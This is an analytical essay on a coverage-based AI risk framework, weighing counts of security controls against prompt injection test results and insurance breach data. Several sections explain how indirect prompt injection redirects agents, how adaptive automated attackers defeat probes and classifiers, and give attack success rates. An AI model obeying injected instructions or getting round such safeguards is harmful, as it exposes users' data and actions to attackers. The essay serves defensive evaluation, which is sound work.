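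The defence is weaker when some controls matter far more than others. Dawes's results depend on predictions changing little when the weights change moderately. For two unrelated measures, a formula that gives the first double weight correlates at 0.80 with one that gives the second double weight. But for the five invented controls, the largest correct weight is 22 times the smallest. If owners tossed a coin to decide whether to install each control, coverage would correlate at only 0.61 with the correctly weighted total.

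Even so, someone who knew nothing else about two systems would do better to use the count than to guess which is more vulnerable. The five controls allow 32 combinations, which form 472 pairs with different success rates. The count ranks 335 of these pairs correctly, ties 86 and reverses 51.

Owners don't choose controls at random, however. Equal weights work best when the measures are unrelated or tend to rise together. Controls may rise together if careful organisations have more of every kind, including the strong ones. But if owners start with the cheapest controls to improve their score, systems with a high count may be more likely to lack the control that matters most. Systems A and B differ in this way. Coverage is therefore likely to be more informative when nobody is trying to raise it.

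Controls also violate the condition that each measure should have the same kind of effect regardless of the others. A certificate does nothing without its matching check, a second filter may add nothing to the first, and two protected routes don't make up for an open third. In Dawes's studies, students could make up for lower test scores with better grades, and nobody was searching each application for its weakest entry the way an attacker searches for an open route.

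Finally, Dawes defends equal weights for comparisons. A university with a fixed number of places only needs to know which applicants are likely to do best. A security team choosing which of 50 similar chatbots to examine first has a similar task, and could reasonably start with those with the lowest coverage. But AI_TAF uses coverage to assign a level to a single system, and a formula can rank systems fairly well even when all of them are too easy to attack.

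## Prompt injection: a threat whose available controls are weak

Ranking systems by coverage helps little if even the best-protected one is easy to attack, which may be true of prompt injection. A language model that reads an email, a web page or a file as data also follows instructions that someone has put in it. The fact-checking assistant faces this indirect form of the attack, where the attacker hides an instruction in a web page and needs no access to the system. In the direct form, users type the instruction themselves.

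The harm from prompt injection depends on what the model can access. A chatbot that only answers questions might give a wrong answer, while an agent, which acts through other software, might send private messages to the attacker. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user.

### Why there is no complete fix

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command.

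A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the outside text as one sequence and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to prioritize their instructions, or mark which text is data, but these measures add a boundary that the technology itself lacks. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Owners should treat it as a residual risk, and a system that can't tolerate that risk may be a bad use for a language model. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

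*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, includes both forms of prompt injection and discusses mitigations for each category of attack, along with their limitations. An assessor who takes controls from such a source can note each control's known limitations beside it, which a yes-or-no entry leaves out.

### Full coverage with unreliable controls

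Advice on prompt injection usually includes most of the following controls. None of them is useless, and none is sufficient.

| Control | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | blocks or flags text that looks like an attack | the attacker words it differently |
| Marking outside text | shows the model which text is data | the model follows it anyway |
| Limited privileges | restricts what the model can read and do | the attacker misuses the remaining access |
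| Isolation | keeps the model away from sensitive systems | harm spreads through permitted connections |
| Human approval | asks a person before risky actions | the person approves without noticing the problem |
| Monitoring | records activity and flags anything unusual | the alert comes after the harm |

A system with all six controls has 100% coverage and low vulnerability on AI_TAF's repaired bands. Even at the highest threat and impact levels, its risk score is 25, compared with 125 for a system with none of the controls. Because coverage is the share of existing controls that are in place, the full set divides the score by five whether it stops 99% of attacks or 10%.

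Suppose researchers then invented a reliable control and the catalogue added it. An owner who hadn't installed it would have six of the seven controls, or 86%. The system's vulnerability level would still be low, although it would lack the only reliable control.

An assessor can limit this error by setting a minimum vulnerability rating. They could rate vulnerability to prompt injection as at least substantial, whatever share of the controls is in place, until a test of the system justifies a lower rating. The choice of minimum is a judgment, but it at least records that the controls are known to be weak.

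### Recognising attacks and limiting damage

Filters and markings are meant to stop the model from following an attacker's instructions. Limits on the model's privileges still apply when it has been fooled, because ordinary software outside the model enforces them. David C recommends putting more effort into such limits than into keeping malicious text away from the model. One simple rule is that a model processing text from an outside party should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools its owner would give that stranger.

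David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword their prompts in endless ways. He also advises caution about any product whose seller promises to "stop" prompt injection.

A count weights both kinds of control equally. Suppose the shop is choosing between two chatbot designs, each with three of the six controls. The figures are invented, and the losses assume that staff catch every improper refund that needs their approval.

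| | Design 1 | Design 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | filtering, marking, monitoring | privileges, isolation, approval |
| Coverage | 50% | 50% |
| Attacks the model follows | 2% | 40% |
| Largest refund without approval | €2,000 | €20 |
| Average loss per attack | €40 | €8 |

The count can't distinguish between the designs. The first would do better on a test that recorded only whether the model followed the attacker, even though it loses five times as much money. To compare them properly, the shop needs to know how often an attack works and what it can achieve. It also has to consider how much the limits reduce the system's usefulness, because customers with larger refunds must wait for staff.

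AI_TAF's impact level could reflect the smaller loss if the assessor judges impact with the refund limit in place. But the limit would then count twice, because it also raises coverage, which lowers the vulnerability level. If the assessor ignores existing controls when judging impact, the limit counts only once, through coverage, and gets no more weight than a phrase filter.

### Attack rates on a shared benchmark

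Developers now publish the results of prompt injection tests. One widely used set of tests began with a public competition in which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected more than 8,000 successful attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios. The team came from Gray Swan (a security company), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes.

Gray Swan builds a benchmark from such competitions by selecting attacks that work on many models. The version in Anthropic's September 2026 system card, a safety report for Claude Fable 5.1, has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The table shows how often an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

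| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without their special safeguards against prompt injection, so their low rates mainly reflect the models themselves. A count of installed safeguards would not show such differences between models.

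The figures also depend on the edition of the benchmark. The Decoder had earlier reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. For its later report, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rate rose to 4.8%. The test setup also changed, because some requests now went to an older model, but Anthropic found that this made little difference on the benchmark for the two Fable models. The new attacks are therefore the more likely cause, and nothing suggests that the model itself got worse. A new edition of a control catalogue can worsen a system's score in the same way.

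Anthropic's comparison leaves out models that competitors had attacked directly, because many attacks work better on the model they were written for. This makes the comparison fairer, but attackers can target any model directly after its release, so the published rates may be too low for a model that has been in use for a while.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the defender's success rate, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79% on indirect prompt injection attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. These figures are averages per query, so they don't show how often a persistent attacker would eventually succeed. OpenAI also used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to both train and test the model, so the model may do less well against other attackers.

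### The same safeguard against a stronger attacker

Defences that hold against a fixed set of attacks generally do worse against attackers who adapt. Anthropic tested its coding agents with two versions of Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios using earlier Claude models. Gray Swan had trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Each version made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, with and without probes, which inspect incoming text and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. The table gives the share of successful attempts and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All three models used extended reasoning.

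| Attacker | Model | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) |
| Earlier | Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) |
| Earlier | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) |
| Stronger | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Stronger | Opus 5 | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Stronger | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes reduced the success rate by about 80% for Opus 5 but only 19% for Sonnet 5. How much the probes help therefore depends on the model, so no fixed number of points could be right for both. Opus 5 with probes was also about as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 without them, but an assessor counting controls would rate Opus 5 as better protected.

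These are harsh conditions. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. The 57% for Fable 5.1 is therefore not a forecast of what customers will experience.

The test also exposed a conflict between safeguards. When a classifier detects a possibly dangerous cybersecurity request, it can pass the request from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, including all those that led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and these may have been easier to handle safely because the classifier didn't assign requests at random. Still, Anthropic attributes nearly all of Fable 5.1's disadvantage against the earlier attacker to the switch, and is working on how the classifiers interact.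 A count of controls would not show this side effect, because adding the classifier would improve coverage against misuse and leave coverage against prompt injection unchanged.

### How much layers raise the attacker's cost

One argument for imperfect controls is that they don't have to stop every attack to be useful. Against the stronger attacker, probes cut the attack success rate on Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13% per attempt. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the attacker would need about eight attempts on average instead of two. Failed attempts also leave traces, and David C recommends watching for failed requests to outside tools as an early sign of an attack.

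Layers at different points can help more. In Anthropic's browser test, attackers had ten attempts in each of 110 environments. Against Fable 5.1, 2.64% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded with both the probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat the two layers independently. The results are encouraging, but the published comparison turns both layers on together, so it can't show how much each one adds or whether their failures are statistically independent.

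Making attacks harder deters some attackers more than others. In the coding test, the probes fully protected Fable 5.1 in only two more scenarios, so an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in 36 of 40. An attacker can also spread attempts over many targets, since one message may reach thousands of agents. At a success rate of 0.1%, a message that reaches 1,000 agents succeeds once on average.

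The average number of attempts can also mislead. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through the screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed 86% of the time within ten attempts and almost always within 200. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Every attempt therefore seems to have failed in some scenarios, while attacks succeeded quickly in others. Anthropic's later test of the same kind used 14 scenarios. If this one did too, the two rates correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios, and the safeguards may have made the difference in only three. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

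Limits on damage strengthen the argument from cost, because they reduce what the attacker can gain. Few people would make eight attempts to get a €20 refund, but many more might do so to get a customer database.

### What a test adds to a count

A test shows how a model and its safeguards behave together, which an assessor can't learn from a checklist of safeguards. In Anthropic's September test of computer use, for example, Fable 5.1's attack rate was 0.07% with or without probes, yet the probes would still count as a control in place.

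If the 110 environments were a random sample of real use, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7% of environments, at 95% confidence. Anthropic selected the environments, so even that bound may not hold for real use. It also developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 before trying them on the newer models, so the result doesn't show how well Fable 5.1 would resist an attacker who had worked on it directly. In a separate post on its browser defences, Anthropic reports that human researchers consistently find more inventive attacks than automated systems do.

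Test settings can be wrong too. Gray Swan discovered that Claude 5 models had been able to use extended reasoning in runs that earlier reports labelled "without thinking". Readers who compared results with and without thinking were therefore comparing settings that were partly the same.

The supplier's test also doesn't cover the buyer's system. The shop can use a published rate as evidence about the model, but the rate doesn't show what its own chatbot may refund, which records it can open or whether anyone reads the logs. A count of the shop's controls does cover these, and it names the missing ones. The administrator could record the two results side by side:

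- controls: five of six in place, human approval missing
- test: 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, 12.8% successful, at least one success in 36
- attacker: automated, trained on the same scenarios
- setup: the model version, its permissions and the safeguards switched on

The last line matters because suppliers replace models quickly. Three weeks after the Fable 5.1 report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. But in tests of agents without the additional production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. A shop that switched to it would need new tests for both threats, even though the shop's list of controls would be the same.

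## Breach and insurance records: does coverage predict incidents?

Insurance claims and breach records can show whether organisations with more controls have fewer incidents in practice, whereas a test shows how one system withstands a chosen set of attacks. The studies in this section cover ordinary information systems, such as office networks and email servers. None of them measures AI systems, so their results apply to AI only by analogy.

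### Eighteen studies of real organisations

Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities. Each compares the security controls of real organisations with outcomes such as insurance claims or infected devices. Woods and Seymour extracted 128 variables and, because the studies measured different things, gave more weight to how each study ranked its controls than to the exact size of the effects.

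Reducing the attack surface, the points where an attacker can try to get in, came first, and installing security patches quickly came second. The insurer Coalition found that customers using software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

An organisation's size, which a coverage percentage doesn't measure, often predicted incidents better than its controls did. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, such as phishing sites. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Another study found that revenue was the best predictor of insurance claims.

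Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. Their clearest example is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. It reduced the risk of compromise by 99% for individual Microsoft accounts, but had the weakest effect of 11 controls when the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared whole organisations. This may be because some organisations had not fully rolled it out, or because Marsh McLennan's clients face more skilled attackers.

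A few gaps in a control can greatly increase risk. In an invented example, a company has 100 accounts, each with a 1% chance of compromise per year without a second proof of identity and 0.01% with it. If compromises are independent, the chance of losing at least one account in a year is 63% with no accounts protected, 10% with 90 protected and 1% with all 100 protected. A company with 90 protected accounts might still answer "yes" when a questionnaire asks whether it uses the control.

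The review also includes a result for a whole set of controls. Gandal and colleagues surveyed firms in Israel and found that six easy controls, including strong passwords and up-to-date software, reduced the share reporting an attack in the past year from 80% to 42%. This supports using the six controls together. But a firm with all six covers 100% of that list and would have low vulnerability on AI_TAF's repaired bands, even though 42% of such firms still reported an attack.

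### Insurance questionnaires and claims

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) compares clients' answers to a security questionnaire with US insurance records from November 2020 to November 2021. The records include paid claims and reports of incidents that led to no insured loss. For each control, the analysts divided the incident rate of organisations without it by that of organisations with it. A ratio of 2 means organisations without the control had incidents twice as often.

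The table gives six of these ratios. The last two columns are calculated from the overall incident rate of 9.6%, assuming that this rate and the adoption rates describe the same organisations.

| Control | Ratio | Organisations with it | Incident rate with it | Incident rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings | 5.58 | 96% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Managed administrator rights on computers | 2.92 | 35% | 4.3% | 12% |
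| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 82% | 7.9% | 18% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% | 5.0% | 11% |
| Practice phishing campaigns | 1.76 | 89% | 8.9% | 16% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% | 7.6% | 12% |

Enforcing secure settings has by far the highest ratio, but that ratio depends on the 4% of organisations that didn't do it. Marsh McLennan doesn't state how many organisations it studied. If it studied 500, only 20 lacked this control and about nine of those had an incident, so the true ratio could easily be 3 or 8. About 81% of all incidents happened at organisations that had the control, because almost all organisations had it.

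The two patching results suggest that the ratios partly reflect the kind of organisation that has a control. Critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, yet a seven-day target for high-severity flaws has the higher ratio. Perhaps only unusually careful organisations set such a short target for less urgent flaws, and their other habits also prevent incidents. The questionnaire asked about targets, so an organisation could answer "yes" and still patch late.

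Requiring multi-factor authentication for remote access had a ratio of 1.25, but requiring it for administrators had a ratio of 0.85 and for the most sensitive data 0.84, so organisations with either of the last two controls had more incidents than those without. Organisations with all three had fewer incidents than those without them, with a ratio of 1.44. Marsh McLennan concludes that multi-factor authentication works only when an organisation uses it broadly. That may be right, but the ratios below 1 could also mean that organisations facing more attacks are more likely to protect their administrators.

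The analysts examined each control separately. They warn against multiplying the ratios because organisations with one control tend to have others. Multiplying the ten highest would imply that an organisation with all ten controls is about 2,000 times safer than one with none.

Newer results also account for how widely a control is deployed. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that the likelihood of a breach was 10% lower for each additional 25 percentage points of computers with endpoint detection software, which looks for signs of an attack on each machine. If these reductions compound, an organisation with the software on every computer would have a 27% lower likelihood of a breach than one with it on a quarter of them. A yes-or-no count of controls could give both organisations the same credit for the software.

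Adoption has also risen. Between the 2023 and 2025 reports, the share of organisations with endpoint detection rose from 82% to 91%, and the share with a target for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). When nearly every organisation has a control, counting it does little to distinguish the safer ones from the more vulnerable.

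### Cyber Essentials and its 92% figure

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have controls in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection, and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body reviews its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent technical tests.

*A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a 2024 National Cyber Security Centre post by Anne W, puts the likelihood of a cyber insurance claim 92% lower for certified organisations than for uncertified ones. A minister had cited the figure a month earlier as proof that the scheme improves security, in a speech the UK government published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*.

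The data come from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification, and neither source gives the number of claims or describes the comparison group. An earlier figure, based on claims in 2022, was that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. If claims are rare, the difference between 80% and 92% may mean little. For example, if 1,000 uncertified organisations made ten claims a year, 1,000 certified ones would make two with an 80% reduction and about one with a 92% reduction.

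The free policy might also affect the number of claims. It covers losses up to £25,000 and is available to organisations with a turnover under £20 million that certify their whole business and opt in, according to *Cyber Liability Insurance* by IASME, which runs the scheme. An organisation with a larger policy elsewhere would probably claim on that instead, and the 92% figure would exclude the incident if it counts only claims on the free policy.

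Certified organisations may also have been safer to begin with, since the few that certify may take security more seriously than the rest. Just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations had a certificate in February 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. But many certify because a customer requires it. In the survey for Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), 35% gave government contracts as their main reason. Comparing the change in these suppliers' insurance claims after the requirement with the change at similar firms without one would give a fairer estimate of the scheme's effect.

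This government-commissioned evaluation didn't measure whether certification reduces attacks. Pye Tait Consulting considered that too difficult because attacks may be infrequent and organisations may not report them. It surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Of the current or former holders, 82% were confident that the controls protect against common threats. But the organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their own security, and Pye Tait thinks they were probably overconfident.

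The evaluation also cites a finding that the controls mitigate 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit over the internet. Woods and Seymour explain why a later version of this analysis, with a figure of 98.5%, overstates real protection. The analysts worked with four hypothetical companies, assumed prompt patching and counted partial mitigation towards the figure. They also chose vulnerabilities at random, whereas attackers choose the ones that suit them.

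The result concerns organisations that passed the whole assessment. Even if certification does prevent most claims, this doesn't show how much protection three of the five areas would give, so the result can't justify a boundary at 60%.

### HITRUST's breach rate

HITRUST, which certifies security, privacy and AI controls, reports that 99.62% of its certified environments stayed free of breaches. Its certification relies less on self-reporting than a questionnaire does. According to HITRUST's *The Cybersecurity Trust Crisis*, customers choose among several assessments (e1, i1, r2 and AI) that draw on more than 60 standards. More than 100 independent firms carry out the assessments, and HITRUST reviews their quality centrally.

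The breach-free share rose from 99.36% over the four years covered in HITRUST's *2026 Annual Trust Report* (2026). HITRUST calls the results "statistically proven outcomes". But HITRUST sells the certification, organisations choose whether to apply, and those that fail don't count as certified. The figure would be more convincing beside the breach rate of similar applicants that narrowly failed.

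HITRUST (2026) compares a breach rate of under 1% for its certified environments with a survey by the insurer Munich Re, in which more than 40% of organisations reported a breach. A certified environment may be only one part of an organisation, such as a single billing system, and a large organisation can have many. In 2024, 0.59% of certified environments had a breach. If an organisation had 86 environments with that rate, and breaches were independent, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one breach a year. Both figures could therefore be true even if certification had no effect.

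HITRUST (2025) confusingly gives the 99.41% as a share of environments and then the 0.59% as a share of organisations. The breached share would be the same for both only if each organisation had one certified environment or the breaches happened to be distributed in a way that made the shares equal.

The controls in HITRUST's AI Security Certification addressed more than 97% of the AI attack techniques observed in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechIntelPro's *HITRUST Q1 2026 Report Highlights Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026). This figure can reveal gaps in a catalogue of controls, but it doesn't measure how often those controls stop attacks. A requirement to filter prompts counts as addressing prompt injection even if most malicious prompts get past the filter. The 99.62% figure covers certified environments in general, so it doesn't show how often AI systems are breached.

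### Why raw comparisons can mislead

Large organisations attract more attacks and can afford more controls. Nearly 31% of large UK businesses hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, compared with 0.2% of businesses with fewer than ten staff. The next table uses invented figures to show how differences in size can hide the benefit of controls.

| Organisations | Coverage | Number | With an incident | Rate |
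|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | low | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Small | high | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| Large | low | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Large | high | 900 | 216 | 24% |
| All | low | 1,000 | 85 | 8.5% |
| All | high | 1,000 | 219 | 21.9% |

High coverage is associated with 40% fewer incidents among both small and large organisations. But when the two groups are combined, organisations with high coverage have more than twice as many incidents as those with low coverage, because most of them are large and large organisations have more incidents. Researchers can correct for this by comparing organisations of similar size, if they also know about other relevant differences, such as sector.

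The error can also make controls look better than they are. Woods and Seymour describe a study in which 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without. Multi-factor authentication has no obvious effect on an organisation's ability to restore its files, so the organisations that use it are probably better prepared in other ways. This could also explain why organisations that practise responding to a breach are 13% less likely to have one, although Marsh McLennan suggests that the exercises themselves encourage better security.

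Better monitoring can make an organisation's record look worse. Suppose it reduces the number of incidents from ten to eight but raises the share that staff notice from 50% to 90%. The number of recorded incidents rises from five to about seven. Better detection affects insurance claims less than incident logs because claims usually follow a noticeable loss, but claims exclude victims who have no insurance or don't claim.

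Incidents can also lead organisations to add controls. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviews the same medium and large businesses and high-income charities over several years. Organisations that had suffered an incident with a real impact were more likely to have improved their adherence to all five Cyber Essentials controls by the next interview. A survey that measured controls and past incidents at the same time could therefore find that organisations with more controls had suffered more attacks, because the attacks had led them to add controls. To test whether controls predict incidents, researchers need to record the controls before the incidents happen.

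False answers usually make a control look less effective than it is. Suppose a control halves the yearly incident rate from 10% to 5%, and 100 organisations have it while 100 don't. If 40 of those without it say they have it, the "yes" group has nine incidents among 140 organisations, or 6.4%. The "no" group still has a rate of 10%, so the measured ratio between the two rates is about 1.6 instead of 2. Some organisations do report controls they don't have, as MORSECORP's false score shows. Insurance applicants have a reason to do so because their answers can affect the price.

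Despite these problems, Woods and Seymour think some of the correlations should be taken seriously. Several studies with different data rank attack surface and patching near the top, and there are good technical reasons to expect both to matter. The evidence is much weaker for controls that only one or two studies tested, and for those inside an organisation's network, which researchers can't detect from outside.

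### Equal weights and fixed cut-offs

These studies give some support to adding up controls. According to Woods and Seymour, individual network settings predict incidents poorly, but scores that combine many indicators predict them much better. This fits Dawes's defence of simple totals, although the companies that produce these scores may not weight every indicator equally.

Marsh McLennan's ratios also suggest that the strongest controls may differ less in weight than those in the earlier invented example, where the largest correct weight was 22 times the smallest. On the same logarithmic scale, the weight for a ratio of 5.58 is about four times the weight for 1.56, the lowest ratio in Marsh McLennan's top ten. But this list leaves out the weaker controls, and the ratios partly reflect the kind of organisation that has each control. The ratios are too uncertain to use as weights, and they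 can't show that equal weights are correct.

Giving partial and full implementation equal credit is harder to defend. The results for multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection suggest that an assessor should record how much of the organisation a control covers. For an AI agent, the assessor could ask what share of its tools require human approval, not only whether any do.

None of the results supports a particular cut-off. Marsh McLennan's adoption rates imply that the average organisation had about seven of the ten highest-ranked controls, which would be medium vulnerability in AI_TAF. But the published results don't show how the incident rate differed between organisations with five, seven and nine of those controls. Also, as adoption rises, more organisations move into the low-vulnerability band, but this doesn't show that their risk is now low.

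According to *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), insurers struggle to tell customers apart by cyber risk, even though they have claims data and lose money when they misjudge a customer. This is partly because they see little of what happens inside a customer's systems. An assessor inside the organisation can see more, but a coverage score discards much of that information.

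### A study to test the levels

To test AI_TAF's vulnerability levels, researchers could score a varied group of AI systems and have independent testers attack them. They should begin with one threat, such as indirect prompt injection, because coverage applies to one threat at a time. Before scoring any system, they would settle on the catalogue edition, the rules for relevance and evidence, and a complete version of the bands.

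Two assessors would score each system separately. If they often disagreed on the level, that would show a problem with the scale before the attacks began. The researchers would also record the model version, the system's permissions, the number of users and how far each control extends.

The testers wouldn't know the scores. They would have the same time and number of attempts for each system, and could adapt their attacks as they learned. An attack would count as successful if it caused a harm defined in advance, such as sending a private record to an outsider. Counting every time the model followed an attacker's instructions would penalise systems that limit the damage. *Control effectiveness* (Erola, Axon and colleagues, 2021) also used live attacks to study security controls, through a capture-the-flag exercise in which participants try to break into prepared systems.

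For their main result, the researchers would check every pair of systems with different vulnerability levels to see whether the one with the worse level also had the higher attack success rate. A scale that did no better than chance would be right about half the time. They should also compare the scale with simpler predictors, such as the model version alone or an expert's quick guess. If the model version predicted attack success better than coverage did, an owner would learn more from checking which model a system uses than from counting its controls.

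The study would need many systems as well as many attempts, because attempts against the same system tend to succeed or fail together. If the testers made 30 attempts on each system, and the correlation between attempts on the same system were 0.2, they would need about 65 systems at each level to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 30% one with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. They would need only about eight at each level to distinguish 20% from 50%. A small study could show whether the lowest and highest levels differ, but probably not whether medium is safer than substantial.

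To test the cut-offs as well, the researchers would need extra systems just above and below each one to see whether the success rate changes sharply there.

A second experiment could show whether the controls cause the difference. Researchers would make many copies of one chatbot and switch on a random selection of controls in each. Coverage would then be unrelated to the owner's size or general care. The results would also show which controls overlap. But real owners don't choose controls at random, so this experiment couldn't replace the study of systems in use.

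The researchers could also follow the systems in use for a year and compare their original scores with later incidents, as in the UK's long-running survey. They should record how closely each owner monitors its system and, if possible, run the same detection software on every system. There may be too few serious incidents in one year to learn much about each level, but they would show whether the attacks in the tests resemble the ones that cause harm in practice.
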